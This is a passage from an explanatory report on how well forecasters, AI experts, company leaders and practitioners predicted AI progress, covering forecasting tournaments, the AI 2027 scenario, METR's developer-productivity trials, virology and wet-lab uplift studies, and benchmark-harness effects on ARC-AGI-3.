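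Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the largest gap between groups. Combining the forecasts would therefore have helped far more than choosing between experts and superforecasters. The medians may have slightly outperformed the no-change rule, but not the trend rule.

### One-year forecasts for 2025

AI progress should be easier to forecast over periods shorter than three years. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents, recruited mostly through social media and a newsletter. Nearly three quarters claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines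 would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, helped compare the median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025:

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
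| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These junior enthusiasts did well on the benchmarks. The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks because OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24%, while the survey was open. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, o3 had already exceeded the median forecast made before the announcement, a year early. People who answered later, whose main advantage was knowing this news, gave much higher numbers.

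The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many respondents doubted that models would give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. All three ratings rose. The median forecasts have Brier scores of 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, and their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than answering 50% each time. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because there were only three questions and OpenAI itself decided the answers.

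Revenue was the largest underestimate, partly because the starting figure was outdated. The companies' combined annualised revenue was already about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But even tripling that would give only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later. The later group was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not significant, so a year of results gave little reason to trust either group's long-term forecasts.

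### LEAP's forecasts and the results of 2026

The LEAP panel has more distinguished members, including highly cited AI scientists and technical staff at frontier companies. In 2025, its median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Murphy and colleagues reported that only 23% of experts gave a central forecast of 90% or more. By September 2026 the best score was 94%, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). AI had therefore passed the 2030 forecasts of about three quarters of the experts more than four years early.

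Expertise in AI made little difference to the panel's forecasts. Murphy and colleagues found only small, rarely significant differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. Superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts.

LEAP's forecasts of task length went out of date even faster. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked how long the best horizon at 80% success would be by the end of the year. The median answers were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, compared with 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May,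 before the survey closed.

This time, superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2028, earlier than experts (2030) or the public (2037). They also raised their forecasts of AI's importance in 2040 more than experts did. Over about nine months, their average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-level scale of how much technologies change society, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Their caution about AI in 2022 may therefore be a poor guide to how they forecast it now.

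### Who expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem?

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven famous problems. Mathematicians had solved only one of them by the start of 2026. Several groups had forecast when AI would solve another, or help to:

| Forecasters | Asked | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 published AI researchers | December 2024 | Median date about 2054 |
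| LEAP experts | August–September 2025 | 20.4% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| LEAP superforecasters | August–September 2025 | 20.5% by 2030 |
| Benjamin Todd, LEAP panelist | 2025 | 7% by December 2027 |
| Dan Mayland, superforecaster | 2025 | 40% by 2030, 80% by 2040 |

The first row comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has repeatedly polled authors at leading AI conferences. Todd says the survey question was about unsolved mathematical problems such as the Millennium problems. The LEAP figures come from 277 experts and 58 superforecasters (LEAP, 2025). A stricter question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), required AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035.

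AI solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems in 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had proved that the equations describing fluid flow can break down, and included a proof for the proof assistant Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the result the same day. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported that a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

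The AI researchers' forecast was less than two years old and wrong by almost three decades. Many of them know exactly how language models work, but they could not use that knowledge to predict when models would produce new mathematics. People inside OpenAI were surprised too. The company had set its system to work on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems a week earlier, and researcher Noam Brown told reporters, "We didn't expect it to solve any", according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

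Mayland, who is also one of LEAP's authors, explained his higher forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The biggest influence was a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Mayland had to judge whether Hassabis was exaggerating. He gave the remark considerable weight, and was surprised that other panelists apparently had not. Hassabis was roughly right about the timing, though a rival company solved one first.

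The wording of LEAP's question will make the scores hard to interpret. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute says so, and Clay waits at least two years after publication. Mayland therefore gave only a 2% chance for 2027. That forecast will probably get an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0004, although AI solved two problems in 2026. If Clay accepts either proof by the end of 2030, the experts' median forecast for that year will score 0.63 and Mayland's 0.36. Readers will not be able to tell from the scores whether a panelist gave a low number because they had read Clay's rules or because they underestimated AI.

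### How well did company leaders do?

Todd compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts, the public, company leaders and himself with 18 months of actual AI progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever leaders expected within six months took six to eighteen months.

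Their best predictions were about technical progress. Besides Hassabis's remark, Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted AI's recent progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

Predictions about how people would use AI were less accurate. In March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve, according to the Business Insider report quoted in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026). When the six months ended, *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* put the share at about 40% of all code, and 20–25% of the code that went into use. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* judged the forecast wrong even if Amodei had meant only code at Anthropic.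 By March 2026, Daring Fireball was more forgiving, describing Amodei's main mistake as putting the point too simply.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a website that tracks prominent predictions. By September it had settled five, and only one had come true: a forecast by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, made in a bet, that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. The four misses included Amodei's forecast about code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and a prediction by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year. (The fourth was Hinton's about radiologists.)

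Five predictions are far too few to calculate a success rate, and the site deliberately chooses the loudest ones. Todd's favourable verdict on the leaders is also based on selected examples, and he is not a neutral judge, because he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. A fair comparison with LEAP would require scoring all the leaders' predictions, which nobody seems to have done.

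### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is easier to check because it gives many dated numbers. It describes AI systems automating AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numbers with events and found that progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026, they updated this to about 75%. At 65%, a development predicted to take 12 months would take about 18, and at 75% it would take 16.

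Individual predictions varied widely around the average. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench Verified score reached 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of the year was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The company reached a $500 billion valuation a few months later than predicted.

Progress on METR's time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as the forecasting model predicted. An error in the first published graph overstated the model's predicted pace, and actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as that graph showed.

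Lifland and Kokotajlo had an obvious interest in grading themselves kindly, but they published a spreadsheet of the individual results and preferred an average over categories of prediction (58–66%) to the higher average over individual predictions (75%). The scenario also described what they considered the most likely course of events, which was faster than their median forecasts. Even if it had been their median forecast, it would have compared well with LEAP's FrontierMath forecast, which was too slow by more than four years.

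### Would predicting "soon" every time look like skill?

Suppose one forecaster gives every AI milestone an 80% chance and another gives every milestone 20%. Neither distinguishes likely milestones from unlikely ones. In a fast year, when eight of ten milestones happen, the first has a Brier score of 0.16 and the second 0.52 (lower is better). In a slow year, when only two happen, the scores are reversed. The difference in their scores reflects how fast AI progressed that year and is almost no evidence of either forecaster's judgement.

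For much of the history of AI, people who predicted rapid progress were wrong. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and Marvin Minsky's 1970 forecast that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years. Both men won the Turing Award. The archive lists only failed and still open forecasts, so it cannot show how often optimists were right.

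AI researchers have not always underestimated the pace of progress. In 2016, AI Impacts asked 352 of them about 32 milestones. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their forecasts "just right" overall. But the group that seemed well calibrated in 2023 was off by almost three decades on mathematics in its December 2024 survey.

The outcomes of many recent questions also share a cause. Companies trained models to reason through problems step by step, and scores rose together in mathematics, programming and cybersecurity. If forecasting errors on the four AI questions in the Persuasion Tournament had a correlation of 0.5, the four questions would count as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6 independent questions under the earlier formula for overlapping experts. Todd's comparison has the same weakness, because someone who expected the faster trend to continue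 would do well on most of its questions.

A better test is whether a person expects more progress than others on some questions and less on others, and is right in both cases. Mayland's forecasts differed from those of other panelists in both directions. His estimate of the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2030 was twice theirs, but he expected self-driving cars to provide only 2.2% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert expected 7.3%. He thought that regulations and the work of expanding city by city would slow the cars' adoption. If he is also right about the cars, general optimism about AI could not explain his accuracy.

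### Benchmark scores and real-world effects

Forecasting AI's test scores and forecasting its effects on the world appear to be partly different skills. An Open Philanthropy analysis of an earlier Metaculus tournament found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. The AI Digest respondents later forecast benchmarks most accurately, and revenue and public opinion least accurately.

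Some real-world effects have come faster than forecast. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Yet most were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

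The biggest dispute of this kind concerns task length. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used new data from OpenAI and Google on the work AI does inside those companies. At 80% success, time horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. The original AI 2027 scenario implied horizons more than 100 times as long as either company's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

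METR's measurements can still be right, because benchmark tasks are self-contained and have clear measures of success, while research inside a company is much messier. But AI 2027 used the length of tasks AI can complete to predict when AI would automate AI research, and the companies' internal figures are more relevant to that prediction. A forecaster could predict METR's benchmark results very accurately and still expect automated research years too early.

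Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, distinguishes claims about the direction of AI from claims about its speed and scale. The record supports forecasts that models would keep improving quickly, including those from many company leaders and *AI 2027*. It supports their dates less well, and their expectations for what happens once AI can do most research less still.

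### How far apart are the forecasts now?

The groups still disagree by decades, partly because they have answered different questions.

| Group | Milestone | Central forecast | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 | October 2023 |
| The same researchers | AI could fully automate every occupation | 2116 | October 2023 |
| AI Digest respondents | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2030 | Winter 2024–25 |
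| AI company leaders | Human-level or superhuman AI | 2026–2029 | By November 2025 |
| AI 2027 authors | Full automation of coding | 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2030s (Lifland) | February 2026 |
| LEAP experts | AI outperforms top professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 2050 | April–May 2026 |
| LEAP superforecasters | As for LEAP experts | 2047 | April–May 2026 |

The first two rows, from an AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers that Grace and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, show how much the wording matters. The respondents' forecasts for AI doing every task and AI doing every occupation were 69 years apart, even though the two sound like nearly the same achievement. The forecast for every task was also 13 years earlier than in the previous survey, in 2022.

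LEAP's definition is demanding too. The AI must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and beat 90% of professionals at nearly all the useful non-physical tasks in their jobs. The dates are also conditional on most panelists agreeing before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert thought this 80% likely and, if it happens, gave a 25% chance of such a system by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

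Different definitions don't explain the whole gap. LEAP's panelists gave these dates before AI had solved either Millennium problem, and they may have changed their minds since. The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, has changed its forecast. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from November 2026, reports that everyone who wrote it now thinks AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

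Anthropic's forecast is due even sooner. In March 2025, the company told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei has compared such AI to a country of geniuses in a data centre. Redwood Research pointed out that Anthropic had not made clear whether a system had to match that description fully or only reach the lower end of a range. Unless Anthropic says which it meant, people could look at the same model in early 2027 and disagree about whether the forecast came true.

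## What do people who work with AI, or in the field it is tested on, judge well and badly?

People who build AI systems or use them daily at work often know things that a test score leaves out, such as which requests a model tends to get wrong, how much correction its work needs, and how much of a job a benchmark doesn't cover. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) mentions AI agents that attempted real tasks from large software projects. The agents, built on an Anthropic model from early 2025, often got the main function working but left out important documentation and tests, or broke the project's style rules. An automatic check of the function alone would have counted these attempts as successes, although the people who maintain the projects would probably have sent them back.

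Some of what practitioners know is tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to write it all down. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, a programmer who has maintained a project for years may know that one odd-looking line has to stay because a few users still have files in an old format. If nobody has written this down, a newcomer, human or AI, could remove the line and pass every test, and users would start complaining a month later. The maintainer might not think to mention the line, or remember why it matters, until they see that it is gone.

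Tacit knowledge helps people recognise a failure when they see one. It is less clear that this knowledge helps them judge how much difference AI makes to their work overall. Researchers at the evaluator METR tested this directly.

### A trial with experienced developers

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks from their project and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. They paid the developers $150 an hour and recorded their screens.

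The trial ran from February to June 2025. When developers could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it, and the average task took two hours.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% shorter |
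| Developers, after the study | 20% shorter |
| 34 economics experts | 39% shorter |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

For a task that took an hour without AI, the developers expected to need about 46 minutes with it. Afterwards, they believed they had needed about 48. The measured average was 71 minutes.

The outside experts had a description of the experiment and could earn up to $50, or in some cases $100, for an accurate forecast. Machine-learning experts did no better than economists, so knowing how the models worked gave them no visible advantage. The developers' estimates were somewhat closer than either group's, but even after months of taking part, they still got the direction of the effect wrong.

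The developers were much better at judging the tasks themselves. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they could not. They could tell long tasks from short ones, which developers get feedback on every day. But they don't do the same task both with and without AI, so someone who fixes a bug in 70 minutes with AI never learns that it would have taken 59 without it. Even years of practice therefore provide little of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein considered necessary for skilled intuition. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, which may be easy to mistake for taking less time.

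Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, already knew their projects very well, and worked on large and complex code. The AI was also unreliable (developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions) and did not use the tacit knowledge the developers relied on. With only 16 developers, the researchers could not establish how much each explanation mattered.

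Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, suspected that people need longer than they expect to learn to use the tools well. The researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, and developers who had used it before slowed down about as much as those who had not. This is evidence against a short learning period, but it is little evidence about someone with hundreds of hours of practice.

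### Did AI speed up developers later?

The 19% slowdown is not a current estimate. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools, covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) reported the results in February:

| Experiment | Developers | Change in completion time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
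| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include the possibility of no effect, but METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than these figures suggest. Developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer did not complete any of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

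For example, suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the other six. AI then reduces the total from ten hours to eight, or by 20%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the researchers see only seven tasks and measure a saving of about 7%.

Even reporting how long a task took had become harder, because some developers ran an AI agent on one task while they worked on another and could not easily say how much time to count for each. METR considered the new data only very weak evidence of how much AI had helped, but conversations with participants convinced it that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. Neither experiment tested the much stronger models of late 2026.

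### Faster work and more valuable work

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent thought AI made their work three times as fast. Respondents' estimates of how much more valuable AI made their work were lower, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question.

The two can differ because people take on extra tasks when a tool makes those tasks quick. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of a week. But without AI the researcher would never have built the display, and it may not matter much to the project, so counting a week saved would greatly exaggerate the benefit.

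Respondents may have exaggerated the value too. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey. They may have been more accurate because they knew about the first trial, or they may have overcorrected. Respondents also remembered AI making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around when the developers in that trial thought they were working faster but were actually slower. The two groups were different people doing different work, so this doesn't prove the respondents' memories wrong, but it is a reason to doubt them.

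The sample is a poor guide to technical workers in general. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views about AI may have been more willing to answer.

### Seven hours a week

Scientists have reported large gains as well. Google, which sells AI tools, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain with Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half used AI every day and that, on average, they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week.

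Seven hours is about a sixth of a 40-hour week, close to the 20% that METR's developers wrongly believed they had saved. The scientists may not have lost time as those developers did, since they did different work with newer tools. But the survey did not measure the time they saved, and accurate estimates are hard to make because a scientist has to imagine a week without AI, decide which tasks would still have been worth doing, and subtract the time spent checking the AI's output. The survey is good evidence that scientists find AI useful, but weak evidence that it saves them seven hours a week rather than two or twelve.

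Their reports of what happens after AI has helped are easier to trust. Many said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Scientists can see that backlog, although not how large it would have been without AI. Mihai Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the tasks AI may still do badly limit discovery. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reported that AI was helping less in the laboratory. If half of a project's time is desk work and AI halves that time, the whole project takes only a quarter less time. Even if the desk work took no time, the project would be only twice as fast.

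Records of how people use AI can avoid some of the problems with asking them about it. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. After about a third of requests, the scientists asked the model to clarify, check or revise its answer. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise.

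This is useful evidence of where the scientists thought AI needed supervision, but it is not an error rate, because a scientist who finds a mistake may correct it by hand or give up without sending another message. In the same study, 98% of survey respondents expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. Using ChatGPT every day gives people little practice at making that kind of forecast, which is about thousands of other people's work.

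### Virologists and the virology test

Domain specialists have a different advantage. A virologist may never have used a frontier model but knows what laboratory work requires. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test's questions are about how to fix problems in virology experiments.

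Most participants in both groups thought this would not happen until after 2030. But Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched a group of top virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey. The experts were well qualified to judge how hard the questions were for people, but this did little to help them predict how soon a model would answer them. The forecasters' general skill was not enough to predict it either.

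The experts had also estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. AI then did so, yet in a later survey with mostly similar questions about risk, the median estimate was again 0.3%. The later survey had different participants and used a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, so it doesn't show that the original experts failed to change their minds. Still, the unchanged median is a reason not to assume that specialists can predict how a new result will change their views.

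### What AI did for novices in a laboratory

Answering questions about experiments is different from doing them. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran an eight-week trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with few instructions. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus several AI models from the summer of 2025. Some of these models had their biosecurity safeguards removed for the trial.

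Before the results were known, 77 people predicted what share of each group would complete all three of the most important tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared their median forecasts with the outcome:

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
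| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters were the most accurate group, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. These differences were not statistically significant, partly because there were so few virologists.

The virologists' largest mistake was overestimating how well novices would do without AI. They expected nearly a third to succeed, more than four times the actual share. Experts often forget how hard a skill was to learn, and someone who has handled cells for twenty years may no longer notice the many small judgements involved. The virologists expected AI to make less proportional difference than the superforecasters did. Their median forecast rose by a third when novices had AI, while the superforecasters' doubled. Both groups were wrong about the direction of the difference, but the ranking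 alone might make the virologists look especially gullible about AI.

The trial does not rule out some benefit from AI. The percentages correspond to about five successes among 76 people with only the internet and four among 77 who also had AI. With so few successes, a rough 95% interval for the effect of AI on the success rate runs from nine percentage points lower to six higher. Doubling the success rate would be close to the upper end. Models have also improved a great deal since then, so a new trial could have a different result.

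Together, the two sets of forecasts suggest a limit to what specialists can judge. Biologists underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test in their field, then overestimated how much it would help beginners in a real laboratory. Raising their expectations of AI in general after the first mistake would have made the second one worse.

### Anthropic's staff and the public

Employees of an AI company use frontier models more than almost anyone. In August 2026, Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 US adults. According to Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, in one set of questions respondents judged when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery.

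Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) reported in *The AI expectations gap* that staff and US adults had similar views of what AI could already do but very different expectations for its future. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

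If daily use of the best models gave people a much better view of what AI can do now, the groups should have disagreed more about the present than they did, unless the public had learned the same things from the news. So the staff's optimism must come mostly from what they expect to change. They may have seen faster progress than the public has, or their answers may reflect who applies to AI companies and who owns shares in them. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

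The two groups predicted AI's effect on different jobs, their own, so both could be right. They seem to have similar ideas about the wider economy. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong. The groups disagree mainly about how quickly AI will improve and how much time it saves. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of US adults said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. These answers are also estimates, not checked against measured times.

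Differences in the answer options make the comparison less exact. The public could answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question, while staff could only skip a question. Anthropic excluded the "don't know" answers. Counting them as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery would have lowered the public's figure from 39% to between 31% and 34%. When the pollster asked a new sample in late September, after OpenAI had announced its Navier–Stokes proof, the figure was 44%, but the survey doesn't show whether the proof caused the increase.

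### When experts are the answer key

The METR and Active Site trials could check people's judgements against measured times or completed laboratory tasks. For some questions, judgements can only be checked against the opinions of other experts. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs, and compared the choices with experts' labels. They found that the best model matched the labels 60% of the time, and estimated that a human expert would match them 77% of the time.

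That second figure limits how well anyone can be scored. Suppose each pair has one right answer, and that the labels and a typical expert are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. If each is right with probability a, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.77

This gives a value for a of about 0.87. About 13% of the labels would then be wrong, so a perfect judge of safety research would score only about 87% on this test. If the experts share mistakes, as people trained in the same field often do, they could agree 77% of the time and still be less than 87% accurate. They might also value different things in a proposal, in which case some pairs have no right answer.

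The model's 60% could also be luck. Coin flips on 92 pairs would match at least 55 labels about 4% of the time, and a lucky result is more likely when researchers report the best of several models. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026) describes a rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

An experienced safety researcher's opinion of a proposal may still be the best guide available. But until someone carries out the proposals and compares the results, a high score mainly shows that a person or model agrees with the people who wrote the labels.

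### Which judgements need a controlled measurement?

Practitioners are most reliable about things they have seen happen. A programmer can report that a model deleted the wrong file, that its code failed a test or that it needed three corrections. One well-documented failure can refute a claim that a model never makes that mistake. But such reports don't show how often the mistake occurs, because people tend to remember and share the most striking cases. To estimate how often it occurs, someone has to record ordinary attempts too, including successful ones.

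Claims about what would have happened without AI need a comparison. In the exercise with biologists that Anthropic ran for Claude 5.2, most participants thought they could not have finished in time without the model. They may have been right, and they knew their own skills far better than any outsider. But METR's developers knew their own skills too, and they still misjudged how AI affected their speed. A second group of biologists working without the model would have been much better evidence than the participants' confidence. A company's claim that AI has doubled its engineers' output needs the same kind of comparison.

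When a trial isn't practical, researchers can still make self-reports more useful. METR recommends asking how much AI changes the value of people's work rather than its speed, and asking managers or people who study productivity instead of relying mainly on individual workers. It also suggests questioning the same people repeatedly to compare their predictions with their later reports. Researchers still wouldn't know what each person would have done without AI, but they should catch some of the larger exaggerations.

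For questions important enough to justify a trial, METR has proposed shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks that participants cannot choose to withhold, and randomly assigning people, rather than individual tasks, to work with or without AI. Assigning by person makes it harder for developers to withhold the tasks they would hate to do without AI, though people who refuse to work without it would still not take part. An AI company could partly avoid this problem by giving a new model to a random half of its teams a month early. Managers who did not know which teams had the model could then judge the work.

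## Who can check a test score or a claimed discovery?

Even in a controlled test, the choice of setup can change which model scores higher. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without rules or a stated goal. It used a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%, according to figures from the benchmark's organisers quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, so OpenAI could truthfully advertise a perfect score even though Anthropic's model did better under the same conditions.

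### What the test setup changed

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, described both setups in September, when it tested an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep as it plays. The adapted setup also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the cost of each run:

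| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The adapted setup cost less at every level of reasoning effort, so higher spending does not explain its better score. Even within the standard setup, the score depended heavily on reasoning effort, and more effort lowered the cost because the model finished games in fewer moves.

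The standard setup is better for comparing Astra with Fable because it gives every company's model the same tools. The adapted setup is a better guide to what Astra can do with tools built for it. Comparing Astra's 100% with Fable's 79% serves neither purpose, because Fable did not have an adapter built for Anthropic's models in that run.

OpenAI's September announcement highlighted the 99.9% score, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%...* (2026). The headline of Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) erred in the other direction by crediting only the setup, or "harness". The adapter gave Astra a better memory, but it did not supply the rules of any game or a strategy for working them out.

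Some setups do give the model a strategy. In July 2026, Zeng, Wang and colleagues raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing the model (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Their setup has the model write each game's rules as a program, test that program against what happens on the screen, and use it to plan moves. The designers of such a setup deserve some of the credit for the score.

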